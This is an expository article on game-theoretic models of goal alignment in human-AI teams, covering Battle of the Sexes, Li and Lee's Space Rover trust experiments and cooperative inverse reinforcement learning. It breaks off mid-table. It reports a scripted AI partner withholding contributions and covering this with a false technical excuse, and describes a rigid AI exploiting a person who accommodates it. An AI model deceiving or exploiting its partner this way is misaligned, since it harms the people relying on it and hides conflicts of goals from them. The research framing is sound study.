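# Dynamic game models of goal alignment in human-AI teams

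## Human-AI teams and games played over time

A human-AI team consists of at least one person and one AI system whose actions and results depend on each other in a joint task. Examples include a driver and a car that does some of the steering, or a programmer and a coding agent. The person and the AI system (the AI partner) keep adjusting to each other, and their goals may differ somewhat. Dynamic game theory models their work as a series of linked decisions in which each side's best action depends on what the other does. Researchers first used the theory to study missiles and aircraft, and have since applied it to human-AI teams. Mengyao Li and John D. Lee, for example, proposed a model of goal alignment in 2022.

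### Sharing a task and sharing a goal

Researchers do not agree on what a human-AI team is. Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, reviewed the literature and found no consistent definition. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 experimental papers into five types of team. These types differ so much that Hughes and Habli doubt whether findings about one apply to another. For example, researchers use the term both for a person and an AI checking faces at the door of a restricted building and for two people and an AI flying a photo reconnaissance mission.

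Interdependence is the most important part of the definitions of a team. Each member's result depends on the other's actions, and Hughes and Habli report that researchers use this to distinguish teams from tool use. A calculator, for example, is not affected by what its user does next and works without predicting it. The dependence can be loose, as when members contribute separately to a pool, or tight, as when they respond to each other repeatedly, which is the case dynamic games fit best.

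Many definitions of a team also require a common goal. Hughes and Habli quote one that requires "the same valued goals", then ask what sharing a goal with an AI would mean, and whether the goal would be shared at the level of the task or of the team. A theory of misaligned teams has to drop this requirement, because otherwise a misaligned team would not count as a team. It can then treat how far the goals agree as something to measure.

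Goal alignment is the degree to which the AI partner's objective ranks outcomes as the person's does. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) measures it by comparing the two sides' utility functions, which assign a value to every outcome. Adding a constant to a utility function or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the preferences it represents, so both functions are first shifted and rescaled to a standard form. Alignment is then 1 − ½d, where d is the distance between the standardised functions, and ranges from 0 for exactly opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones.

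Dynamic game models of human-AI teams treat alignment and capability separately. A self-driving car may take the motorway when its passenger prefers the seafront road, either because its objective favours speed or because it has the passenger's exact preferences but miscalculates. The passenger cannot tell from the back seat which has happened.

A team can also fail when its members are capable and share a goal but take actions that clash. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls this miscoordination. For example, driving on the left or the right is safe as long as everybody picks the same side. The researchers trained one copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, following US practice, and another to pull over to the left, following Indian practice. This pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with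 2 of 40 for copies without the special training.

Two players have the same goal only if their preferences are identical, so that they win or lose together. Players who both want a prize that only one can win have symmetric preferences, but they are rivals. When preferences differ, the conflict remains even if each player knows exactly what the other will do. Players with identical preferences can coordinate by talking, because one can announce its move, the other can adapt, and neither has a reason to lie. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) illustrates the difference with traffic. Choosing which side of the road to drive on is a coordination problem, while getting drivers to stay on that side when overtaking would save them time is an incentive problem.

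### The parts of a game

In a game, each player chooses among actions and receives a payoff that depends on every player's choices. Engineers often use costs instead, which players minimise; a cost is a payoff with the sign reversed. In a general-sum game, the players' interests need not be identical or exactly opposed, and most teams fall into this category.

The state is the set of variables that summarise the current situation. It might be position and speed for a robot arm, and for a team it may include trust or what each side believes about the other. A policy is a rule that gives a player's action for each situation or for each action of the other player. For example, "careful, unless my partner went fast last time" is a policy, while "fast" is a single action. A best response is the action or policy that serves a player best, given what the other does.

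In a static game the players choose once. In a dynamic game they act repeatedly, and earlier actions change the later situation or what the players know. Molloy (2026), in *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming*, an introduction for readers of the Australian Army Journal, sets this beside the mathematics of a single decision-maker:

| | One decision-maker | Several decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
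| One decision | Optimisation | Static game |
| A sequence of decisions | Optimal control, including reinforcement learning | Dynamic game |

A differential game is a dynamic game whose state changes continuously according to a differential equation. Rufus Isaacs developed the theory in the 1950s to find the best way to steer a missile chasing an aircraft that is steering as well as it can to escape. His players had completely opposed goals, but the same kind of equation can also describe a person and a robot who share control of one movement.

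Optimisation has an obvious idea of "best". Games do not, because what is best for one player may be bad for the other, and so the theory has several ideas of a solution. Write U₁(a, b) for the person's payoff and U₂(a, b) for the AI partner's when the person uses policy a and the AI uses policy b. The pair (a, b) is a Nash equilibrium if neither side gains by changing its own choice alone:

U₁(a, b) ≥ U₁(a′, b) for every other a′, and U₂(a, b) ≥ U₂(a, b′) for every other b′.

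In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader chooses first, expecting the follower's best response. If the person leads, they pick the action a that maximises U₁(a, R(a)), where R(a) is the AI's best response to a. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* that this assumes a particular best response by the follower. If the follower has two equally good replies, the leader needs a rule to predict which one the follower will choose.

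An outcome is Pareto optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. An equilibrium need not be Pareto optimal. In the prisoner's dilemma as Molloy describes it, two prisoners serve one year each if both stay silent and two years each if both testify. If only one testifies, that prisoner goes free and the other serves three years. Each prisoner does better by testifying, whatever the other does, so the equilibrium is for both to testify, even though each would serve a year less if both stayed silent.

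### Careful or fast

Suppose a person and an AI work together on a job in rounds. In each round, each chooses to work carefully or fast without seeing the other's choice. They make progress only if their choices match. The person would rather they both work carefully, but the AI's objective favours both working fast.

| Person's payoff, AI's payoff | AI: careful | AI: fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Person: careful** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
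| **Person: fast** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Game theorists call this the Battle of the Sexes. Any match is better than a mismatch under both objectives, but which match is better depends on the objective. The pair scores about 0.57 on Sourbut and colleagues' alignment measure, if one standardises by subtracting the average payoff and uses ordinary Euclidean distance.

In a single round where both choose careful, switching alone would cut the person's payoff from 2 to 0 and the AI's from 1 to 0, so neither switches. The same reasoning applies when both choose fast. Both matches are therefore Nash equilibria, called pure because neither player randomises. Both are also Pareto optimal, and the payoffs give no basis for selecting one over the other.

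In a third equilibrium, both sides randomise. Suppose the person chooses careful with probability p. The AI then expects p × 1 from careful and (1 − p) × 2 from fast. It is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which gives p = 2/3. Suppose the AI chooses careful with probability q. The person expects 2q from careful and 1 − q from fast, and these are equal at q = 1/3. Each side's probabilities depend on the other side's payoffs because they must leave the other side indifferent between the two options. Both choose careful with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 and fast with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, so they match in 4/9 of rounds on average and get nothing in the other 5/9.

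*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) works through the same payoffs for a couple choosing a film, and calls the mixed equilibrium fair because both sides have the same expected payoff. That payoff is 2/3, which is less than the 1 that the worse-off side gets in either pure equilibrium, so either pure equilibrium would be better for both.

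In a repeated game, the two can do better by taking turns, careful in one round and fast in the next. Each then averages 1.5, and no round is wasted. Their choices in every round form an equilibrium of the one-round game, so neither side gains by breaking the pattern. People do find such patterns. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) describes experiments by Hawkins and Goldstone on a related game in which players must avoid each other instead of meeting. Turn-taking emerged much more often when players moved continuously and could watch each other's approach before committing, and some pairs came close to perfect alternation.

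In another case, the AI never adapts and plays "fast" in every round. The person plays "careful" in the first round and then, in each later round, plays the best response to the AI's previous action.

- Round 1: careful meets fast, and both get 0.
- Round 2: the best response to fast is fast, so the person switches. The person gets 1 and the AI gets 2.
- Round 3 onwards: the AI does not move and the person has no reason to, so the team stays on fast.

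After 100 rounds the person has 99 points and the AI has 198, whereas taking turns would have given each of them 150. The person's only mistake, if it was one, was to accommodate the AI. The team matched in 99 of the 100 rounds, so its coordination score would be close to perfect. That score would not reflect the misalignment, which lies in which match the team settles on.

This is also the Stackelberg outcome with the AI as leader. A leading AI would choose fast because it expects the person to follow. If the person led instead, they would choose careful, for payoffs of 2 and 1. The rigid AI gets the leader's payoff without foresight, because being unable to adapt works as well as a commitment, provided the other side adapts.

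A team can still fail to coordinate when both sides adapt. In co-adaptation, the person and the AI each change their behaviour in response to the other. In a crude form of it, both simultaneously copy the other's last action. If they start from the same mismatch, with the person careful and the AI fast, the person switches to fast while the AI switches to careful. They then switch back and repeat the cycle indefinitely, so their actions never match and they earn nothing.

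OpenAI's GPT-4 has behaved much like the rigid partner. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had it play ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes against a simple program that took turns between the two options. GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option, even though it could correctly predict the program's moves from round 5 on when asked. When the experimenters asked it to predict the program's move before choosing its own, it began to alternate from round 6. So GPT-4 could forecast its partner's moves, but it didn't use those forecasts in its choices without being prompted to predict first.

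That was an early model. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 newer models on 38 games and found coordination rates between 0.62 and 0.85. Those rates pool results from six games, two of which are versions of this one, and a coordination rate does not show which side gave way. The opponents in both studies were programs or other models, so neither study shows what a person would have tolerated.

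### When a partner counts as nature

The usual way to build an AI that acts over time on incomplete information is with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP has one decision-maker, the agent. It also has a state that the agent cannot see directly, a set of actions, probabilities for how the state changes after each action, observations that give partial evidence about the state, and a reward. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state, together called its belief, and picks actions that earn high reward on average under that belief. Everything else, including any people, is part of the environment.

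Molloy uses an old term, the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, for the error of attributing to chance what another agent did on purpose. The name refers to the castaway, who wrongly thought he was alone with nature. Molloy's article makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiments. His plainest example is a machine that mistakes an enemy's change of position for luck, and a machine can misread a teammate's actions in the same way.

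Go back to careful or fast. Say the AI has watched the person choose careful in 80 of 100 rounds and treats this as a fixed frequency, like the chance of rain. Careful is then worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 a round and fast is worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so it plays careful. But the frequency held only under the AI's old behaviour. If the person is someone who follows, sustained fast play would bring the AI 2 a round. The calculation contains no trace of the AI's influence over the person. (In this instance the person is lucky that it doesn't.)

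A single-agent model works when the person reacts by a fixed and known rule, because a designer can write that rule into the state-transition probabilities and treat the AI's problem as one of optimisation. It stops working if the person revises the rule after seeing how the AI uses it. Cai and colleagues make a related distinction between adapting to another player's strategy and adapting to changes in what people value. They model changing values with something like a POMDP, which has one set of actions, one utility and the person's values as the hidden state. The AI estimates those values, but the person makes no choices in the model.

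The mistake is most harmful when it concerns the person's goals. In the team that settled on fast, the person values careful work twice as highly as fast work, but chose fast in 99 rounds of 100 only because the AI did. If an AI that learns preferences from behaviour read this record as that of someone acting alone, it would find overwhelming evidence that the person likes working fast.

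## Li and Lee's model of goal alignment

Mengyao Li, then a doctoral student in industrial engineering at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and her adviser, John D. Lee, published *Modeling Goal Alignment in Human-AI Teaming* in the 2022 proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. Li (2023) drew on the paper in her dissertation, *Measure and Manage Trust in Human-AI Conversations*, to say that research on people and automation had never challenged the assumption that the two share a goal. She also drew on it to say that an AI partner can damage trust by showing a purpose that differs from the person's intent, even when it performs well.

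The second point builds on Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They based trust on a system's performance (what it can do), process (how it does it) and purpose (what its designers meant it to do). Li calls it a performance violation when the AI partner is less capable than the person thought, and a purpose violation when it is pursuing a different goal from the one the person expected. The car that takes the motorway could be an example of either.

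### Where the conflict comes from

In Li's leading example of misaligned goals, a fleet of connected cars coordinates to keep all traffic flowing, seeking an optimum for everybody, while each passenger wants the local optimum of arriving as soon as possible. Goals can also conflict when time horizons differ, because people often prefer a small benefit now to a larger one later, while a designer can give an AI system any time horizon.

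So in the cases that motivate the theory, the AI partner is the public-spirited one and the person is the one tempted to defect. (The experiments below mostly reverse these roles.)

Li argues that goal alignment must be a repeated, two-way process, and suggests conversation as one way to do it. She borrows the rational speech act model from linguistics, in which a listener assigns a probability to each way the world might be and updates it after every sentence. Suppose the AI partner in the careful-or-fast job initially thinks the person is equally likely to prefer careful or fast work. The person says, "Let's check each part." If someone who prefers careful work would say this 80% of the time, and someone who prefers fast work 20% of the time, the probability of "careful" rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The speaker chooses the sentence that will move the listener's probabilities in the right direction.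 Li offers this as a direction for research and did not fit the model to data.

### The Space Rover game

Li built the Space Rover Exploration Game for her dissertation to study purpose violations in the laboratory. Its rules are separate from those of the 2022 paper. The game combines two standard games from economics. In the trust game, an investor sends money to a trustee, the money grows on the way, and the trustee decides how much to send back. In the threshold public goods game, players contribute to a common pot that pays out only if it reaches a set level.

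A person and an AI partner play 15 rounds, and each starts every round with 10 units of power. The person first gives the AI g units, between 0 and 10. The AI is supposed to double what it receives, which leaves the person with 10 − g and the AI with 10 + 2g. Each then divides its power between its own rover and a team rover. The person predicts the AI's division before seeing it. If the team rover has received at least 200 units by the end of the game, it pays out at twice the rate of the individual rovers and the players split the proceeds equally. Otherwise, both lose what they put into it.

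Li scripted the AI's behaviour. In rounds 1 to 5 and 11 to 15, the AI doubled all the power it received and put all its power into the team rover. It failed only in rounds 6 and 9. For half of the participants, these were performance failures, in which the AI did not double the power. For the other half, they were purpose failures, in which it put only 60% of its power into the team rover and kept 40% for its own rover.

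Take a person who gives the AI 6 units every round and puts the remaining 4 into the team rover, and suppose this person has the AI that fails on purpose:

| Round | AI's power | AI to team rover | Person to team rover | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 22 | 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 22 | 22 | 4 | 130 |
| 6 | 22 | 13.2 | 4 | 147.2 |
| 7 | 22 | 22 | 4 | 173.2 |
| 8 | 22 | 22 | 4 | 199.2 |
| 9 | 22 | 13.2 | 4 | 216.4 |
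| 15 | 22 | 22 | 4 | 372.4 |

The team passes the threshold in round 9 despite the AI's second lapse. If the AI had failed on performance instead, and the 6 units had not been doubled, it would have held 16 units in rounds 6 and 9 and contributed all of them, bringing the final total to 378.

The team rover loses g units in a performance failure and 40% of the AI's power, or 4 + 0.8g units, in a purpose failure. The second loss is larger for every g the rules allow, so participants in the experiment who trusted the AI less after a purpose failure may have been reacting partly to the bigger loss. Li acknowledges that the study did not specify how large the loss from each kind of failure was, and leaves this to later work.

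The payoffs also make the conflict of interest fairly mild. If the two-to-one rate means that each unit put in the team rover yields two, split equally, then a person who contributes one unit gets one back, and so does the AI. A unit put in the person's own rover also returns one, so the person loses nothing by contributing as long as the team reaches the threshold.

Giving power to the AI is better still. If the AI doubles a unit and contributes everything, the person gets two units back. The person gets back 1.2 units in a round with a purpose failure, and 1 unit in a round with a performance failure, the same as from keeping it. A purely self-interested person who expects the team to succeed should therefore continue giving the AI power even after it has failed. This is a problem for an experiment that uses the amount given to measure trust.

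### When the AI partner held back

Li ran the game online with 180 people in six groups of 30. The groups differed in how the AI failed and in what it said afterwards. After each failure, the AI either carried on without comment, apologised and explained, or apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again. Participants rated their trust after every five rounds on items scored up to 7.

| AI's failure | AI's message | Trust, rounds 1–5 | Rounds 6–10 | Rounds 11–15 |
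|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | None | 5.99 | 5.97 | 6.13 |
| Performance | Apology, explanation | 5.73 | 5.49 | 5.75 |
| Performance | Apology, promise | 6.16 | 5.85 | 5.93 |
| Purpose | None | 5.88 | 5.28 | 5.66 |
| Purpose | Apology, explanation | 6.00 | 5.70 | 5.92 |
| Purpose | Apology, promise | 5.96 | 5.25 | 5.72 |

Without any message, performance failures barely changed trust, while purpose failures lowered it by 0.6 points. In Li's statistical model, the extra drop from purpose failures was 0.59 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.92). Some of this extra drop persisted into the last five rounds, when the AI was fully cooperative again. This is the main evidence that a mismatch of goals damages trust separately from any lack of skill.

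People who saw the AI hold power back also rated its performance lower. Li interprets this as a spillover, in which people mistake a failure of cooperation for a failure of ability. A simpler explanation is that the scale may not separate the two bases of trust as cleanly as the theory does. Its four performance items were "consistent", "dependable", "predictable" and "reliable", and a partner that contributes everything for five rounds and then 60% in the sixth really is less consistent and less predictable.

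After purpose failures, trust fell by 0.30 when the AI gave an explanation and by 0.71 when it made a promise, which was slightly worse than saying nothing. In its explanation, the AI apologised for not giving the full amount and added, "My sensors need some power for calibration this round." This presented an apparently selfish choice as a technical necessity, so people who believed it no longer had evidence that the AI had a different goal. The result may show how easily a partner can talk a person out of seeing a conflict of goals, more than it shows how to repair trust after one. The promise was more plainly flawed, since the AI made it in round 6 and broke it in round 9.

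People's behavior in the game only loosely followed their ratings. The type of failure had no significant effect on how much power they gave the AI, as one would expect if giving remained the better choice throughout. Their contributions to the team rover are harder to interpret. Li measured these as a share of the person's available power, on a scale from 0 to 10. In the groups that got no message, her estimates imply that contributions fell by 1.37 points after performance failures and rose by about 0.36 after purpose failures. Li concludes that people compensated for a partner that held back. She calls this pattern "Distrust & Take charge" and distinguishes it from three others: trusting the AI and cooperating, trusting it and exploiting it, and distrusting it and defecting.

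Under the rules, the person's best response to a less cooperative AI is to compensate by cooperating more. Suppose the team rover stands at 190 before the last round, and the person has given the AI nothing, so the AI holds 10 units. If the AI contributes all 10, the team reaches 200 and the person doesn't need to add anything. If it contributes only 6, the person must add 4 or both players lose everything they have put in.

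But the evidence that people did this is weak. The difference between the two kinds of failure only just reached significance (p = 0.049). People's forecasts also didn't fall much. Li estimates that the share they predicted the AI would contribute stayed almost flat in the group whose AI held back without comment, and rose by 0.79 points in the matching performance group. The AI's true share dropped from 10 to an average of 8.4 on the same scale. Participants had been underestimating how much the AI would contribute, so its lapses brought it closer to what they already expected. The threshold was also not very demanding, since two players who put in 10 units each, without any transfer, would reach it in round 10.

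A second experiment repeated the game with 120 people, and after its failures the AI spoke in one of two synthetic voices. Li had altered the voices' resonance and pitch variation to imitate people speaking to a partner they trusted more or less. Purpose failures again lowered trust more than performance failures did, by an extra 0.58 points in the model, so the central finding held up in a new sample. The compensation did not reappear. Contributions to the team dropped by 2.14 points in rounds with failures, and Li reports no effect of the kind of failure. Every AI in the second experiment apologized, which could explain the difference, but a tendency to take charge would be fragile if an apology were enough to remove it.

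People gave the AI less power in the final five rounds when it had used the less trusting voice than when it had used the more trusting one. Men nevertheless rated the less trusting voice as more trustworthy, finding it kinder and more considerate. An AI partner's manner can apparently change how much a person invests in it even when its goal stays the same. Li raises the ethical worry that designers could use such cues to induce people to act against their immediate interests.

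### Sharing staff between hospitals

Seven years before the rover experiments, Chiou, another of Lee's doctoral students, studied what people do when an automated partner is more or less willing to share. *Human-Agent Cooperation to Support Resilience* (Chiou, 2016) used a microworld, a simplified computer simulation of a workplace. A person scheduled patients for one hospital and an automated agent did the same for another. Either could pass staff to the other. The work came in slow and fast periods, so one hospital could have staff to spare when the other was overloaded.

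Chiou distinguishes coordination, which is managing how tasks depend on each other, from cooperation, which is being willing to give something up to work towards the shared goal. A scheduler who gives away a nurse may soon need that nurse. The two hospitals have a joint score, but each scheduler also sees how many patients their own hospital has treated.

The experiments varied the agent's cooperativeness and the rules for sharing. Under negotiated exchange, one scheduler asked for staff and the other accepted or refused. Under reciprocal exchange, a scheduler could give staff without a request or any guarantee of a return. In the first negotiated experiment, 36 people worked with both a high-cooperation and a low-cooperation agent, and half of them worked with the high-cooperation agent first. A second negotiated experiment reversed the order of slow and fast periods. The reciprocal experiment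 had 50 people, 25 with each kind of agent, and the person's busy period coincided with the agent's slow period.

Under negotiated exchange, people gave more staff to the high-cooperation agent, and the pair treated fewer patients when the agent was uncooperative. Under reciprocal exchange, people gave staff to the high-cooperation agent sooner, when it could make better use of them. Reciprocal exchange moved more staff between the hospitals than negotiated exchange did and produced higher joint scores.

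That last comparison is between separate experiments, so the sharing rule may not account for all of the difference. In the negotiated version, an incoming request covered the control panel on people's screens, which probably slowed them down whatever they thought of the agent. Still, the result shows that the same pair of objectives can produce a better or worse team depending on whether members have to ask for help, which an account of alignment based only on goals would miss.

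Reciprocity was a poor indicator of how well a team was doing. In the first negotiated experiment, people reciprocated with the low-cooperation agent but not with the high-cooperation one, possibly because they could count on a generous partner whatever they did but had to keep giving to a stingy one. In the reciprocal experiment, more reciprocity with the low-cooperation agent did not improve joint outcomes. Two schedulers can reciprocate equally while both give too little or too late.

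### Why people answer the same conflict differently

Chiou's participants gave less, or gave later, to a partner that shared less. In the rover game, there are signs that some people gave more to such a partner. Payoffs may be one reason for the difference. A scheduler who passes staff to an uncooperative partner takes a risk and may get nothing in return, while a rover player who withholds power close to the threshold could lose everything already invested.

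Li suspected that payoffs dominated behaviour in her game, and proposed testing this by cutting the team rover's advantage from 2:1 to 1.1:1. She expects that people might then distrust the AI and defect. The arithmetic supports this expectation, because at 1.1:1 a person would get back only 0.55 for each unit they put in the team rover, compared with 1 from their own rover, so contributing would become a sacrifice.

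Experiments with other games have had similar results. *Understanding Human-AI Cooperation Through Game-Theory and Reinforcement Learning Models* had people play against learning programs in either the prisoner's dilemma or Hawk-Dove, a game in which two players compete for a prize and both do worst if they fight. People and programs cooperated significantly more in Hawk-Dove, where the best response to an aggressive partner is to back down, than in the prisoner's dilemma, where the best response in a single round is to defect. Cooperation was also higher when the programs used a learning method called deep Q-learning.

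Li uses attractors, an idea from dynamical systems theory, to describe how payoffs might affect trust. An attractor is a pattern of behaviour that a system settles into from many different starting points, like a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. In her proposal, the person's initial trust sets where the ball starts, a violation pushes it, and the payoffs shape the valleys. A small push leaves the pair in the same valley, but a large one may send them over a ridge into lasting distrust. The proposal therefore predicts that two people could see the same violation and end up with very different levels of trust because one started nearer the ridge, a difference that a simple average would hide.

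An earlier chapter of Li's dissertation is consistent with this account. It found that people who used automation of low reliability differed more and more in their trust over time. A model that combined reliability with length of exposure explained this spread better than fixed differences between individuals did. That study examined faulty automation, though, not conflicting goals. The rover experiments could not show people settling into valleys, because Li pooled the behaviour into three blocks of five rounds, and the AI returned to full cooperation in the last block whatever the person did.

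*Team cooperation dynamics in mixed-motive teams*, an online study, comes closer to observing how a conflict of goals develops. Players of a social dilemma game chose between selfish actions, which earned them more but drained a shared resource, and cooperative actions, which earned them less but helped the team. They could message each other during play. Cooperation remained stable in teams whose strategies were aligned at the start, while trust and cooperation fluctuated in misaligned teams. Messages helped by reducing players' uncertainty about whether a teammate had different motives or merely less skill.

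Players generally trusted cooperative teammates more, but in teams that stayed misaligned, even cooperative players ended up with low trust ratings. This suggests that a long conflict can harm the reputation of the side that isn't causing it. The outcome was worse than any in the rover game, where trust partly recovered once the AI behaved well. Uncooperative players also tended to think they were more skilled, which gave them a reason to remain uncooperative. The project's summary includes no sample size or effect sizes, so these findings are best treated as hypotheses with some support.

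The rover data support Li and Lee's claim that people respond differently to mismatched goals than to incompetence, though the mismatch also hurt the team more than incompetence did. The data provide much less evidence about the case that motivated the theory, in which an AI partner serves the common good better than the person would like. The rover AI came closest to this in its cooperative rounds, when it gave everything to the team. People rated it highly in those rounds, but it never required them to give up much in return.

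The experiments also do not show goals becoming aligned. Li and Chiou both fixed the AI partner's degree of cooperation in advance, so only the person could adapt. The rover AI followed its script even if the person contributed nothing. For future work, Li proposes an AI partner that infers the person's goals from their behaviour and changes its strategy accordingly.

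## Teams in which only the human knows the goal

Li suggested future work on an AI partner that infers the person's goals from their behaviour, but a well-developed model of this already existed. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL; Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined a game between a person and a robot in which both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what earns it. Researchers call games of this kind assistance games.

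Unlike the rover AI, the robot in a CIRL game has no reason to hold anything back. On Sourbut and colleagues' alignment measure, the robot's and the person's payoffs would score a perfect 1. Misalignment in CIRL comes entirely from the robot's missing information. The robot serves the person's goal but may be mistaken about what that goal is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast CIRL with the economics of employment, where workers have desires of their own and employers design incentives around them.

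The model grew out of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which a program watches someone act, assumes the actions are close to optimal, and infers the reward that would explain them. A robot that adopted the inferred reward as its own might watch someone make coffee every morning and then try to get coffee for itself. CIRL avoids this by making the robot's objective to maximize the person's reward. IRL also treats the person as working alone, but someone who knows that a robot is learning might explain the steps, show it where the spare coffee is, or let it try and fail.

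### The game and its reduction to a POMDP

A CIRL game is a tuple ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩:

- S is the set of states of the world.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and the robot.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions.
- Θ is the set of possible goals, and θ is the one the person has.
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward, which is the same for both players.
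- P₀(s₀, θ) is the probability of each starting state and goal. Both players know it.
- γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The person sees θ at the start and the robot never does. At each step both see the state, choose their actions, and see what the other did.

Planning for two agents with private information is extremely hard in general, because each has to reason about everything the other may have seen. CIRL is easier because the only private information is the person's goal, θ. The game can be treated as the problem of a coordinator who doesn't know θ and instructs both players before every move. The coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a decision rule that lists an action for each possible goal, such as "bread if you want a sandwich, tomatoes if you want soup". It then sees what the person does and updates the probability of each goal. Because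 the coordinator is a single decision-maker with a hidden state, the game becomes a POMDP with |S| × |Θ| states. The best pair of policies therefore needs only the current state and the robot's current belief about θ.

The reduction leaves many decision rules to search. A person with four actions has 4² = 16 decision rules if there are two possible goals, and 4⁶ = 4,096 if there are six. The coordinator is also imaginary, so the solution describes what the pair could achieve if they had agreed on a code before the person learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that such an agreement is infeasible with real people.

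### Why a person who acts as if alone is a poor teacher

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this with a small example. A person makes two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts out considering all values of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

A person who ignored the robot would make two staples when θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips when it is above 0.5. The robot's best response is to make more of whatever the person made. For example, after seeing two staples, it estimates θ at 0.25 on average and makes 90 staples. It would make 50 of each only after seeing one of each.

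If θ = 0.49, the person very slightly prefers staples. Making two staples earns 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 directly, and the robot then adds 90 × 0.51 = 45.9, for a total of 46.92. Making one of each earns 0.02 less directly, but the robot then adds 50, which is 4.1 more, for a total of 51. In general, one of each is better than two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), and better than two paperclips when 51 > 92θ. The person should therefore make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55.

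So if the robot expects the person to act as if alone, the person's best response is to do something else, which means that acting as if alone is not part of an equilibrium, even though it looks like an expert's demonstration. The robot's best responses to the three signals do not change when the person adopts the new policy, so the new pair of policies is an equilibrium.

In simulations with 500 random reward functions, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared expert and instructive demonstrations of how to move around a grid. The expert went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, which taught the robot little about the rest of the grid. The instructive path visited several rewarding areas, and the robot lost less reward after learning from it.

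### Waiting as a signal

In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) studied teaching in a cooking task. A person wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or tomato soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes) but can't tell the robot which. In each round, the person and the robot each prepare one ingredient or do nothing. They earn a reward only if they make the meal the person wants.

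The robot begins with meat, which both meals need. Suppose the person chooses at random among the ingredients that suit their meal, as if cooking alone. They would then prepare bread half the time if they wanted a sandwich and a third of the time if they wanted soup. If the robot initially considered the two meals equally likely, seeing the person prepare bread raises its probability of a sandwich to (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6, which gives it little guidance on what to prepare next.

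In the CIRL solution, the person prepares tomatoes if they want soup and waits if they want a sandwich. Waiting would only delay a cook working alone, but here the robot can infer that the person wants a sandwich, because someone who wanted soup would have started on the tomatoes. If the team has two rounds, the person can wait and the pair can still finish the sandwich, since they have time to prepare four items and it needs only three. Malik and colleagues found that the CIRL pair always made the right meal, while the IRL pair failed up to half the time.

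They could solve such games because they had found a way to avoid searching the person's decision rules. Dynamic programming works backwards from the last step, using a Bellman update to compute the value of acting now from values already computed for later. During this calculation, the robot's plan σ is known. It consists of an action aᴿ and a rule v that gives the robot's later plan after each thing the person might do. Since the person knows θ, the algorithm can work out what each of their actions is worth:

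Qᴴ(s, aᴴ, σ) = Σ T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) × α(s′), summed over the next states s′.

Here s includes the goal, and α(s′) is the value of the robot's later plan v(aᴴ) from the next state. The algorithm keeps the person's best action and discards the others:

value of σ at s = R(s) + γ × max Qᴴ(s, aᴴ, σ), taken over the person's actions aᴴ.

The search then covers only the robot's actions. With two ingredients and three recipes, the time needed to find an exact solution fell from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds. The older method ran out of memory with four recipes, but the new one solved the problem with six in 0.31 seconds.

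The update also works for imperfect people. Instead of taking the maximum, it can average over the person's actions, weighting each by its probability, provided that these probabilities depend on the Q-values. Malik and colleagues tested combinations of simulated people and robots with four recipes. Averaged over the robots, teams succeeded 94% of the time when a rational person taught and 91% when a noisy person did. When the person acted as if alone, the success rates fell to 70% and 41%, respectively. The robot's expectations affected success much less than whether the person taught.

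Real people may teach a robot without being asked. In a pilot study, 12 participants cooked with a CIRL robot and an IRL robot, and many said they behaved much the same way with both. One said that with either robot she chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as she could. The CIRL robot did clearly better only with five recipes, the hardest setting. Ten of the 12 preferred the CIRL robot, but the experimenters had told them which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which merely observed, which may have shaped their opinions.

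### People who make mistakes and cannot read the robot's mind

The original CIRL solution assumes a perfectly rational person. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) instead assumes a noisily rational one, who chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value to the team. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they choose the best action more often.

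The value of an action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on how likely the person is to choose that action for each goal. Fisac and colleagues look for a fixed point, where the person's choices and the robot's interpretations are consistent with each other. They call the person pedagogic, for choosing actions partly for what they convey, and the robot pragmatic, for interpreting them in that light. With four recipes, the pair cooked the right one this often in simulation:

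| Person's rationality | IRL: person acts as if alone | CIRL: pedagogic person, pragmatic robot |
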